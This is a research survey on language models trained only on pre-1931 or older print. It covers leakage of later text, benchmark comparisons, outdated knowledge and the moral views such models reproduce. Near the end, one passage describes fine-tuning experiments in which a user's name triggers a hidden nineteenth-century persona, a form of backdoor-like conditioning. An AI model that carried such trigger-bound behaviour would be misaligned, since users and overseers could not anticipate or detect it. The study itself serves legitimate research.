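For a vintage model, the worst dating error is one that makes a recent text look old, because it can cause temporal leakage, in which text or facts from after the cutoff year get into the training data. Even if only one in a thousand of talkie's 260 billion training tokens were too recent, that would be 260 million tokens, as much text as 1,100 Harvard volumes of average length.

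Some old books contain text added later. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, a news article about talkie, gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Editors also add footnotes and commentary. Libraries add notices, and Lowry-Duda and colleagues found and removed 40,128 copies of one about a fine of five cents a day for late returns. Digitization adds text too. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

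Pattern rules like those TypewriterLM's makers used on library stamps and publishers' details work well for text with a predictable form, but they cannot recognize a modern introduction, which reads like any other prose. Harvard's cleaned dataset separates each book's front and back matter from the main text, so a curator can drop all the forewords. Doing so would also remove the original prefaces, and it would leave the footnotes in place.

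The leaks that Luo and colleagues could trace came from wrong dates. Their filter relied on the main catalogue date, which for a periodical can be the year it began, not the year a given volume was printed. TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The probable source is a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

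Both series are US government publications, which are free of copyright from the day they appear, so a public-domain collection can include volumes from the 1960s or later. A copyright check usually keeps out recent books by private authors, but not recent government reports. A curator should therefore begin with long-running government series and take each volume's year from its title page. Searching the text for years also helps, since a volume dated 1882 that repeatedly mentions 1918 is almost certainly misdated. A single mention is weak evidence, because OCR can turn 1818 into 1918.

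Talkie's makers filtered text by date and also used a classifier to look for anachronisms. A simple classifier of this kind learns which words and phrases are common in later text but rare or absent before the cutoff, and flags documents that contain too many of them. It can catch a misdated book about television, but a two-page modern preface in a 400-page book is harder to detect because nearly all the words in the document are old.

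The classifier let some later text through. When a user asked who was president in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering, and The Decoder reports that facts about the Second World War and the United Nations also got through. A model limited to text from before 1931 could have guessed Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York, but not the names of the laws. Talkie dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although both date from 1933. Right names with wrong years would fit a model trained on only scattered references to the New Deal. Talkie may also have picked up the names in post-training, which used a modern model.

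The name "Roosevelt" is a hard case for any filter that relies on words. Theodore Roosevelt was president from 1901 to 1909, so "President Roosevelt" appears often in genuine text from before 1931. A classifier would have to identify which Roosevelt a passage means, and short passages often do not make that clear. Similarly, "new deal" was already an ordinary phrase, and people wrote about a "world war" from 1914 on.

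Leaks are also rare, so removing all of them would mean discarding many good documents. Suppose that 5,000 of a million documents contain later text, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would remove 4,500 leaks along with 9,950 good documents, and 500 leaks would remain. A stricter setting would catch more leaks but also discard more good text, mostly from the last years before the cutoff, because that text most resembles what came after. This would be a considerable loss for a collection like Harvard's, which already has few books from the 1920s. Testers can look for the remaining leaks by questioning the finished model about later events, but they can only check events they think to ask about.

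## Testing what a model trained on old print knows

Vintage models give the clearest evidence of how the age of a text affects what a model knows, because their training data contains almost nothing newer to correct it. For the same reason, they exaggerate the effect of old print on general-purpose models. Descriptions of the year 2026 by Talkie, a vintage model, feature steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder. A general-purpose model trained on the same old books would also have far more modern text on the same subjects.

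### Talkie and its modern twin

The only intended difference between talkie and its modern twin is the training text. Levine and colleagues trained the twin on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The two models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

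About half of the gap therefore doesn't indicate poor training text, since even a model trained on flawless transcriptions from before 1931 would fail a question about transistors. Levine and colleagues suspect that OCR errors and a different mix of subjects cause the rest. A library full of law reports and sermons contains less of the material on a modern knowledge test, even where the facts have not changed.

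The results fit either cause. If scanning errors were the main cause, talkie might be expected to lag on language understanding too, which it hardly does. But errors could also damage knowledge more than grammar, because a model has many chances to learn how sentences work and perhaps only a few to learn a particular name, and a scan may garble those few. The twin may have a third advantage, since web pages sometimes contain the test questions and answers, which old books cannot contain.

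Four small models, alike except for their training text, could separate these causes:

| Comparison | Difference it measures |
|---|---|
| Raw OCR of old texts against accurate transcriptions of them | Scanning errors |
| Accurate transcriptions against web text chosen to match their subjects | Period |
| Subject-matched web text against ordinary web text | Subject matter |

The three differences add up to the whole gap between a model trained on raw scans and one trained on the web. The experimenters would have to delete web pages that contain test questions, or they would count the advantage from those pages as an effect of period. They would also need transcriptions of ordinary books and newspapers, because existing ones favour famous literature. Talkie's OCR experiment made the first comparison, but it reported an average over 63 evaluations, which does not show how much of the knowledge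 gap comes from scanning errors.

Another test measured what models can do with a subject missing from their training data. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of vintage and modern models some example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse, though they improved slowly with scale. Their correct answers were all single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus in a program that encodes a message by shifting its letters, so that the program decoded the message instead.

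### TypewriterLM's scores

Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with four other vintage models and two modern ones. They used ARC, which has an easy set and a challenging set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing scores about 25% on each of the three tests. The scores below are for a model's base version where it has one.

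| Model | Parameters | Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1837–1899 | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion | 1800–1875 | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | to 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | to 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
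| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | to 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | to 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie's larger size and larger training set probably explain much of its lead over TypewriterLM. Measured as parameters multiplied by tokens, talkie's training took about 3.3 times as much computing. The loss formula used earlier to interpret talkie's OCR experiment predicts a loss of 2.18 for TypewriterLM and 2.10 for talkie, with slightly more of the difference due to tokens than to parameters. Scanning noise is a less likely explanation, because TypewriterLM's makers kept only Harvard books with high OCR scores, while talkie's corpus includes newspapers, which are harder to scan. Talkie also had scientific journals, patents and 17 more years of science to learn from.

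GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 7.5 points higher than TypewriterLM on ARC-Easy, although it has about a fifth as many parameters and was trained on less text, 40 gigabytes of web pages. Model size and the amount of training text therefore don't explain its lead, but noise, subject matter and the modern wording of the questions might. Qwen3-4B is also smaller than TypewriterLM, but its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 250 times as many as TypewriterLM's. Its training text also differs in period and quality, so nobody can tell from these scores how much each difference contributes to its lead.

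TypewriterLM nearly ties with GPT-2 XL on ARC-Challenge, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of real reasoning ability. But both models score only about three points above guessing, so the near-tie may only mean that the test is too hard for both.

TimeCapsuleLLM does worse than Mr. Chatterbox on every test despite having more than three times the parameters, and the most plausible explanation is noise in its training text. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026), a hobbyist's account, describes a model with only 14 million parameters that trained on clean books first because the files were in alphabetical order. The model got steadily worse when it reached the TimeCapsule dataset, which was full of broken words and OCR debris. This is an anecdote about a tiny model, but it is consistent with the test scores.

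Luo and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly. They removed HellaSwag questions that depended on knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 of 10,042. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the remaining questions in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The rewritten set has 2,048 questions.

| Model | Original | Timeless topics only | Rewritten in older prose |
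|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing modern topics from the test changed little, but having Claude rewrite it to imitate old prose cut Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM from 30 points to 14, and talkie almost caught up with Qwen3-4B. A large part of what looks like missing ability in a vintage model may be unfamiliarity with modern English. The size of the effect is uncertain because Claude's imitation may be strange in ways that real old prose is not, which could also lower the modern models' scores.

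### HISTORY-EVENT

Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT to check whether a model's knowledge stops at the date it should, since questions about school science and everyday scenes reveal little about this. They took the set's 2,344 events, which date from 1700 to 2025, from Wikipedia's timelines and used them in two tests.

The first test measures surprise, or how improbable an event's description is to the model. The prompt asks what the model thinks about an event, then gives a short description and the year. Only the description and year are scored, in bits per byte (BPB), a measure Lowry-Duda and colleagues also used on Harvard's books. TypewriterLM's base version averaged 1.235 for events up to its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. Over a 60-letter description, that difference is about 22 bits, which makes the later text roughly four million times less probable to the model. Talkie's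 averages were 1.138 and 1.605.

Scores for the modern model Llama 3.1 stayed fairly level from decade to decade, so the later descriptions are not simply harder to predict. The vintage models' scores began to rise shortly before their cutoffs, perhaps because books about an event keep appearing for years afterwards, and a model whose cutoff comes soon after the event was trained on few of them. In a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, Levine and colleagues found that talkie's surprise climbed most for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

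A high average can hide a few leaked facts, so in the second test Luo and colleagues asked the model directly whether it knew of each event, what the event was, and what year it happened. They dropped descriptions that contained a year, which left 2,148 events, and kept the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and explain. Gemini also judged the answers. Under the strict criterion, an answer needs the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed criterion requires only the detail.

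| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, chat (1,030 examples) | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, chat (287,860 examples) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
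| GPT-1900, chat | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A correct answer about an event before the cutoff counts as knowledge, and one about a later event counts as leakage. A low leakage rate can understate how much later text got into the corpus, because a model that recalls little of its corpus will also recall little of what leaked. TypewriterLM's larger chat version gave one strictly correct answer about the 1,168 later events. If it can recall only 6.2% of the events its corpus covers, that answer suggests that text about some 16 later events got in, though an estimate based on a single answer could easily be far off. Leaked knowledge can also be too vague to meet the strict criterion. Talkie scored 0.0% on it, although Levine and colleagues found that the model knows some details of the Second World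 War and the United Nations.

The low recall before the cutoff may also understate what the model knows. Wikipedia describes events in today's terms, and a model trained on text from the time may know the same event under another name. Gemini's selection favours events that are still famous, so a scandal that filled the newspapers of 1880 may be missing from the test.

Talkie's jump from 2.9% to 34.5% after post-training is the hardest figure to interpret. A base model tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so much of the gain could come from facts that the base version had learned but did not produce. TypewriterLM also improved, by about sevenfold, after post-training on answers drawn only from old passages. But talkie's post-training included conversations with a modern Claude model, which could have supplied some facts. Giving the base version several answered questions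 as examples before each new one would show how much it had learned before post-training. *Wieszcz-XIX* avoids the problem by comparing its Polish vintage models only with modern base models, one of them close in size to its 107-million-parameter model.

A model with a training cutoff can also mix perspectives from different periods within the centuries its training text covers. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define words whose meanings had changed with industrialization, it described a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle but a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive".

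### Questions from the period itself

Modern tests measure knowledge that a model trained on old print lacks. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what such a model might know, using 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, most of them by little-known authors. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and nearly all the correct answers come from the texts. In one version of the test, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability per token.

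| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing to a brief | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| The same Qwen model, further trained on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

Talkie leads its twin on knowledge by 10 points here, though it trails on modern tests. Old print seems to give a model different knowledge as well as less of it. The lead is uncertain because the knowledge column covers at most 234 questions and because the style of the answers affects the scores. Some of the wrong answers are in modern prose, and a modern model assigns them a higher probability than a genuine Victorian sentence. Style matters most in the other two columns, where the answers are longer.

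Further training on old print improved the period style of two existing general models but did not add to their measured knowledge. In the Qwen rows, this training quadrupled the score for filling gaps but slightly lowered the knowledge score. Underwood and colleagues got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when models wrote their own answers. After the training, its prose matched the requested date much better, with the average error falling from 27.5 years to 2.9, but its knowledge score dropped from 68.9 to 62.7.

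An earlier study, *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021), found a different kind of benefit. It continued the training of BERT on British Library books from 1760 to 1900. The resulting models generally did better on text from their own period, in tasks such as working out which sense of a word a writer meant. A curator who wants a model to read old language better may therefore have good reason to add old print.

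When models write free answers, the largest modern ones score far higher than talkie on knowledge of the nineteenth century. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1, and talkie's chat version scored 22.6. Training on a great deal of modern text evidently does not crowd out this knowledge, and modern histories and reference works probably add to it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training text's period, because GPT-6 Astra is also a much more capable model in general.

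Older general models confused periods. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that prompting the best models of the time to write as historical people did not produce convincing results. On *Chronologic*, GPT-4o's answers read as if written 79 years after the requested date, but GPT-6 Astra's were only four years late. The newest models' remaining fault is caricature, such as adding "thee" and "thou" where a Victorian novelist would not have used them.

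### Outdated knowledge in general models

A general model could also repeat an outdated claim as current. The best tests of this come from medicine, where reviews and guidelines are dated and later editions often reverse earlier ones. These tests cover changes since about 2000, so they measure how models handle outdated knowledge in general, not the effect of training on old print.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews had changed their verdict. Eight models gave the old verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would match the old one a third of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that the models had learned outdated medicine. The paper's more useful finding is that older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones in the roughly 3-trillion-token corpus behind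 the open model OLMo 2. Old claims have had longer to spread across the web, and models tend to learn repeated claims better.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used a better design. Each of their 721 questions offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and the two wrong alternatives together only 2.9%. Random errors would have fallen more often on the two alternatives than on the outdated recommendation, so GPT-5 had apparently learned the old guidance. An outdated recommendation may also resemble the current one more closely than the alternatives do, which would account for some of the difference. The models were only a quarter to a half as accurate on questions about what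 an older guideline had recommended as on questions about current guidelines, so they had not reliably learned when the old advice applied.

Supplying the current guideline in the prompt does not fully solve the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. Most failures did not simply repeat old advice. Qwen3-4B, for example, fully applied only 58.5% of the changes but kept outdated content in just 5.9% of its answers. That content may have come from the old recommendation in the prompt rather than from training.

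Evidence on outdated science is more limited. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats an invalidated claim, but one example cannot show how common this is.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) study beliefs closer to those found in old print. They had general models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible "aether" carries light. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training Llama 3.3 on 300 answers in character raised the score of such period beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14.2%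 of the time. A more intensive method, which trained the model on a character's whole outlook, raised the score by 0.124, and the model defended the beliefs 62.3% of the time.

Llama 3.3 could therefore state an old belief in character while still mostly representing it as false. This makes it less likely that a small share of old print would lead a general model to present the aether as current physics, but the experiment changed a finished model, not its pretraining data. None of these studies trained otherwise identical general models with and without old print. Researchers could do so by adding different amounts of pre-1931 text to the same web data, then testing the models with questions like those of Guan and colleagues. The options for each question would be the answer accepted in 1900, the current answer and plausible errors.

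## Testing which moral views a model takes from old print

A model trained on a book that defends slavery may or may not reproduce that view, and post-training may later suppress it. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of what the corpus contains, what the base model reproduces, and how post-training changes its answers. A polite chat model may still have a base version that learned offensive views.

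Some studies examine the texts by rating passages or measuring which words occur together. Vintage models, which are trained almost entirely on old text, show what a model reproduces from it, especially in their base versions. There is less evidence on what survives post-training. The best test would be to ask a model the same moral questions before and after post-training. The closest results come from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples.

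### Which views the texts contain

Testing would naturally start with a count, by decade, of the moral views in a corpus that developers train on. Makers of corpora and models have offered warnings instead. Cargnelutti and colleagues caution that the Boston newspapers may contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on Chinese text from before 1840, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Neither warning includes an estimate of how common such views are.

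A count would be feasible for a single subject. For example, a curator could sample passages about votes for women from each decade of the Boston newspapers and have readers mark each one as for, against or neither. With 400 passages from a decade, the share in each category would have a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points. Readers would also need to record whose view it is, since a newspaper may print a speech to attack it. A list of offensive words cannot distinguish a view from an attack on it, because an abolitionist pamphlet and a defence of slavery share much of their vocabulary. This is also a problem for toxicity filters.

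Social scientists have used a cheaper measure since before large language models existed. They train a separate set of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, on the text of each decade. They then check whether an occupation such as "nurse" is closer to words for women or to words for men:

association = cos(nurse, women) − cos(nurse, men)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In 2018, Garg and colleagues applied this method to twentieth-century American text and found that the gender associations of occupations changed broadly in line with women's share of those jobs.

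That match suggests that the embeddings reflect who did the work at least as much as what writers thought of it. An essay that attacks a stereotype puts the same words together as one that repeats it, so an association between words doesn't by itself show a writer's opinion. Poor OCR also changes which words come out as neighbours, as Todorov and Colavizza found, so an apparent change in a stereotype between two decades could partly be a change in scan quality. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), a thesis, includes a chapter on measuring overlapping biases in eighteenth-century newspapers, which are among the hardest texts to scan.

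A newer version of this method fine-tunes a language model on the books of each decade and examines what the model writes. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), a Llama 3 model trained on books from the 1950s described chief executives as men in 60% of its answers and as women in 8%. For the 2010s model, the figures were 42% and 22%. In answers to a prompt about women's partners, references to same-sex relationships rose from 2% to 12%. These results show that a model can pick up a period's habits of description from its books. But a novel with a male chief executive describes the business world of its time and doesn't necessarily imply that women should stay out of it.

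### ProgressGym's nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closest to counting moral views by era. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. GPT-4 scored a random sample of passages from 0 to 1 on each of five values: religion, democracy, liberalism, expectation of progress and avoidance of uncertainty. A simpler statistical model, trained to predict those scores from embeddings of the passages, rated the rest.

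The average for religion peaked in the sixteenth century and dropped sharply after the seventeenth. Qiu and colleagues connect this with the Reformation and the Enlightenment, but the sources of the text could also explain it. The shares below are based on each source's number of documents multiplied by their average length.

| Source | Documents | Average length in characters | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
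| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 15,146 | 68.6% |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 115,688 | 18.0% |
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 314,328 | 10.8% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 309,769 | 2.5% |

Early English Books Online consists almost entirely of works printed before 1701, many of them sermons and religious pamphlets. Pile of Law consists of legal and government documents, mostly American and mostly recent. The fall in religion begins at about the point where Early English Books Online ends. Court opinions seldom mention God, whatever the judge believed, so some of the decline probably reflects the change of source. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the changing mix of sources may bias their results.

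The religion ratings are also unreliable for the nineteenth century, which supplies much of the digitized print. Qiu and colleagues measure how well the statistical model reproduced GPT-4's scores with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For religion, R² was between 0.79 and 0.86 from the fourteenth century to the eighteenth, but −0.05 for the nineteenth, so the ratings could not tell more religious texts from less religious ones in that century. The century's average may still be roughly right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For the other four values, R² in the nineteenth century was between 0.25 and 0.70.

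The corpus has a different weakness in its earliest centuries, because its medieval texts must come from later editions and translations. It is 99.94% English, and printing in English began only in the 1470s. Qiu and colleagues' example for 1269 is *The Lady Poverty*, a religious allegory in modern English with a modern transcriber's note at the top.

They also used a small language model, Mistral-7B, to correct OCR errors and modernize older English. One passage dated 1491 now begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". The original probably used an old expression for a person likely to die. If the rewriting can change a sentence's meaning this much, it may also have changed some of the moral views in the texts.

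Qiu and colleagues produced 18 models by further training two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had judged free of moral opinions and references to any period.

The test of the models' values started with 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires, which were expanded to 5,104, partly using a language model. In one question, a student who has missed a graded assignment can either accept the situation or invent a family tragedy. Another is about how to interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe, with God's purposeful creation as one of four options.

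The answers produce scores on 19 dimensions. Ten concern moral rules, such as not deceiving people. Five measure how much weight a model gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists call moral foundations. Four concern traditional, modern, postmodern and "integrated" worldviews. Each score combines the probabilities the model gives to the relevant answers across several wordings of a question.

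Qiu and colleagues compared models of nine centuries by the cosine similarity of their scores. On worldviews, models of distant centuries were generally less similar than models of neighbouring ones, with some exceptions. On moral foundations, the models of all nine centuries were very similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been relatively stable throughout history.

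The measure may explain part of that stability, because cosine similarity tends to be high whenever all the scores are positive. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on care and fairness and 0.5 on loyalty, authority and purity, while another scores 0.6 on care and fairness and 0.8 on the other three. Their cosine similarity is 0.93, even though their outlooks are quite different.

The models may also have kept much of the morality that Llama 3 had already learned. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, mostly modern. All nine centuries of ProgressGym text come to roughly 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of that. Text used last in training has more influence than its size suggests, but it does not erase what the model learned earlier. When asked about God and the King, the thirteenth-century model generated the reply that "in many monarchies" people often consider the King to be appointed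 by God. This sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject, though one answer proves little.

Qiu and colleagues concede that their models seem to reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. They trained a second set in the hope of doing better and added an unmodified Llama 3 model for comparison. A stronger control would be a Llama 3 model trained further on recent text with the same mix of law, religion and fiction as the text from a given century. Any remaining difference between that model and the century's model would be better evidence of a change in values.

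ProgressGym is mainly meant to test ways to keep a model's values from being fixed at one moment, and it uses the century models in place of people. In one test, the model under training has to follow the century models through eight steps, for a maximum of 8 points. Retraining it at each step scored 7.03 with one common method of learning from preferences and 3.58 with another. Sharp drops usually meant that the training had broken the model's ability to follow instructions. These scores are useful for comparing training methods but add no evidence about what people believed.

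Averaging the views of a century's writers can hide their disagreement. If half condemned a practice and half defended it, the average would be the same as if everyone had been undecided. Underwood and colleagues designed *Chronologic* to avoid this problem. They argue that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people in 2026 do. Many of the questions therefore specify the kind of person writing as well as the date.

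One question in *Chronologic* asks how important the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. The expected answer comes from Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian who in 1922 credited Indians themselves. A wrong option comes from an 1882 British colonial report that credits Macaulay. Both are genuine views from the period, and a model that blended them would represent neither writer. But *Chronologic* tests whether answers fit their context, not how a model judges right and wrong.

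### How vintage models answer moral questions

Vintage models avoid ProgressGym's main weakness because their pretraining includes very little modern text. Most published evidence about their moral views consists of sample outputs, which are anecdotes. For example, the Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* continued a phrase from the period with antisemitic text, but continued a neutral prompt with a birth notice. These outputs show that a prompt's wording can matter a great deal, but not how often the models produce antisemitic text.

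Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, went further and gave talkie and GPT-5.5 the same set of moral questions. They adapted 12 items from old opinion polls, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The items cover:

- married women's paid work and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage
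- marriage between people of different races
- same-sex relations and the employment of an openly gay teacher
- the death penalty, euthanasia, the physical punishment of children and police permits for guns

Yakura and colleagues turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary. One describes a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both, and stops just before the judgment. The model supplied a one-word verdict, then a reason. The team sampled each item 25 times per model and chose one representative answer, giving priority to the side the model took most often.

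The two models gave opposite answers on 10 of the 12 items. In Talkie's answers, the death penalty for murder and spanking a misbehaving child were both "justifiable", and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

This is the best available evidence that a model trained on old print gives different moral answers from a modern one, but the figure of 10 out of 12 overstates how much they differ in general. Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects and favoured General Social Survey questions on which public opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 initial samples, so the researchers made it choose a side, which may account for some of the opposition.

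To check talkie against real opinion, its answers were compared with the oldest Gallup results. It agreed with the majority on five of the eight Gallup items, and random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. Without the abortion item, which asked only about a specific case, it agreed on five of seven, and guessing would do at least that well 23% of the time. The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, after talkie's cutoff, and opinion may have changed in between. Even a perfect match would not show whether talkie had learned the public's views or only those of people who got into print.

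Yakura and colleagues found that the samples included verdicts both for and against euthanasia and the physical punishment of children. If the writers in talkie's corpus disagreed about these subjects, a good model of that corpus should produce both views. The share of samples on each side would therefore describe a vintage model better than its most common answer.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which version of talkie it used. One appendix describes the model as instruction-tuned, and another says it had no instruction tuning. The difference matters because Levine and colleagues used Claude models in post-training, which may have softened some of the views talkie learned from old print or introduced new ones.

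In the main experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk with one of the models and predict its moral verdicts. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Talkie's answers evidently struck participants as less moral than they had expected. In free conversation, participants often pointed out that talkie's answers supported equality in general but were harsh about particular groups. Broad questions about equality may therefore miss prejudices that questions about specific groups reveal.

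GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, ability and post-training as well as in the age of its training text. Yakura and colleagues point out that talkie's modern twin would make a closer comparison. Researchers could give the same unfinished sentences to the base versions of both models and count the moral verdicts in the completions. They could then repeat the test with talkie's chat version to see which answers post-training had changed.

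Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models, could show how answers change with the cutoff date of the training text. According to Luo and colleagues, its makers trained the models on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If later models were more supportive of married women working than earlier ones, that difference would be easier to attribute to the text than a difference between unrelated models. But each later model would also have been trained on the older text, so a change in opinion would appear later and weaker in the models' answers than in the text itself.

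Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview". They also warn that social values from after the cutoff could have leaked into the model, which is harder to detect than a leaked fact. If a vintage model's output mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the model was certainly trained on later text. But a defense of racial equality could come from a leak, modern post-training or one of the many people who defended it before the cutoff.

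### Old bird names and the nineteenth-century persona

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues suggested that a small amount of old text can change how a model answers questions on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then answered questions that had nothing to do with birds as if it were a nineteenth-century person. The effect was much weaker in models with public parameters.

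In a November 2026 follow-up, *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that adding examples with current bird names can make the effect much stronger. They trained two small public models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. In the examples with archaic names, the request came from "Michael" and the answer might be "Swallow-tailed Hawk". In the examples with current names, the request came from "James" or "Alice" and the answer was a name from the same book that is still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". After training, they asked the models ten general questions and had a language model judge whether each answer showed a nineteenth-century persona.

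Trained on 600 archaic examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 current examples raised the rate to 71.9%, and Gemma reached 77.3% with the same mix. Both models rarely showed the persona to people with other names. The number of archaic examples still mattered. Gemma reached only 7.7% when a training set of the same total size included 100 of them. Adding general instructions instead of current bird names had no effect.

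The likely reason is that the current names provide a contrast. When every training example includes both a bird request and the name Michael, the model cannot tell which of them goes with the old-fashioned answer. Once it has also been trained on bird requests from other people with current answers, only the name Michael distinguishes the archaic ones. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for how much of the trait appears when the name is present:

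L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of archaic examples, n_c is the number of current ones, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the current examples resemble the archaic ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and with q at 1, the formula gives 3% for 600 archaic examples alone and 28% after adding 20,000 current ones. The change matches the experiment in direction but not in size, because the constants were not fitted to the bird data.

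Clarke and colleagues found that their judge was lenient, so the percentages may be too high. The percentages also do not measure moral views, because the judge checked for a nineteenth-century persona in general. A model can use old-fashioned language or describe the telegraph as new without holding nineteenth-century views on race or women.

### Why fine-tuning results may not apply to pretraining

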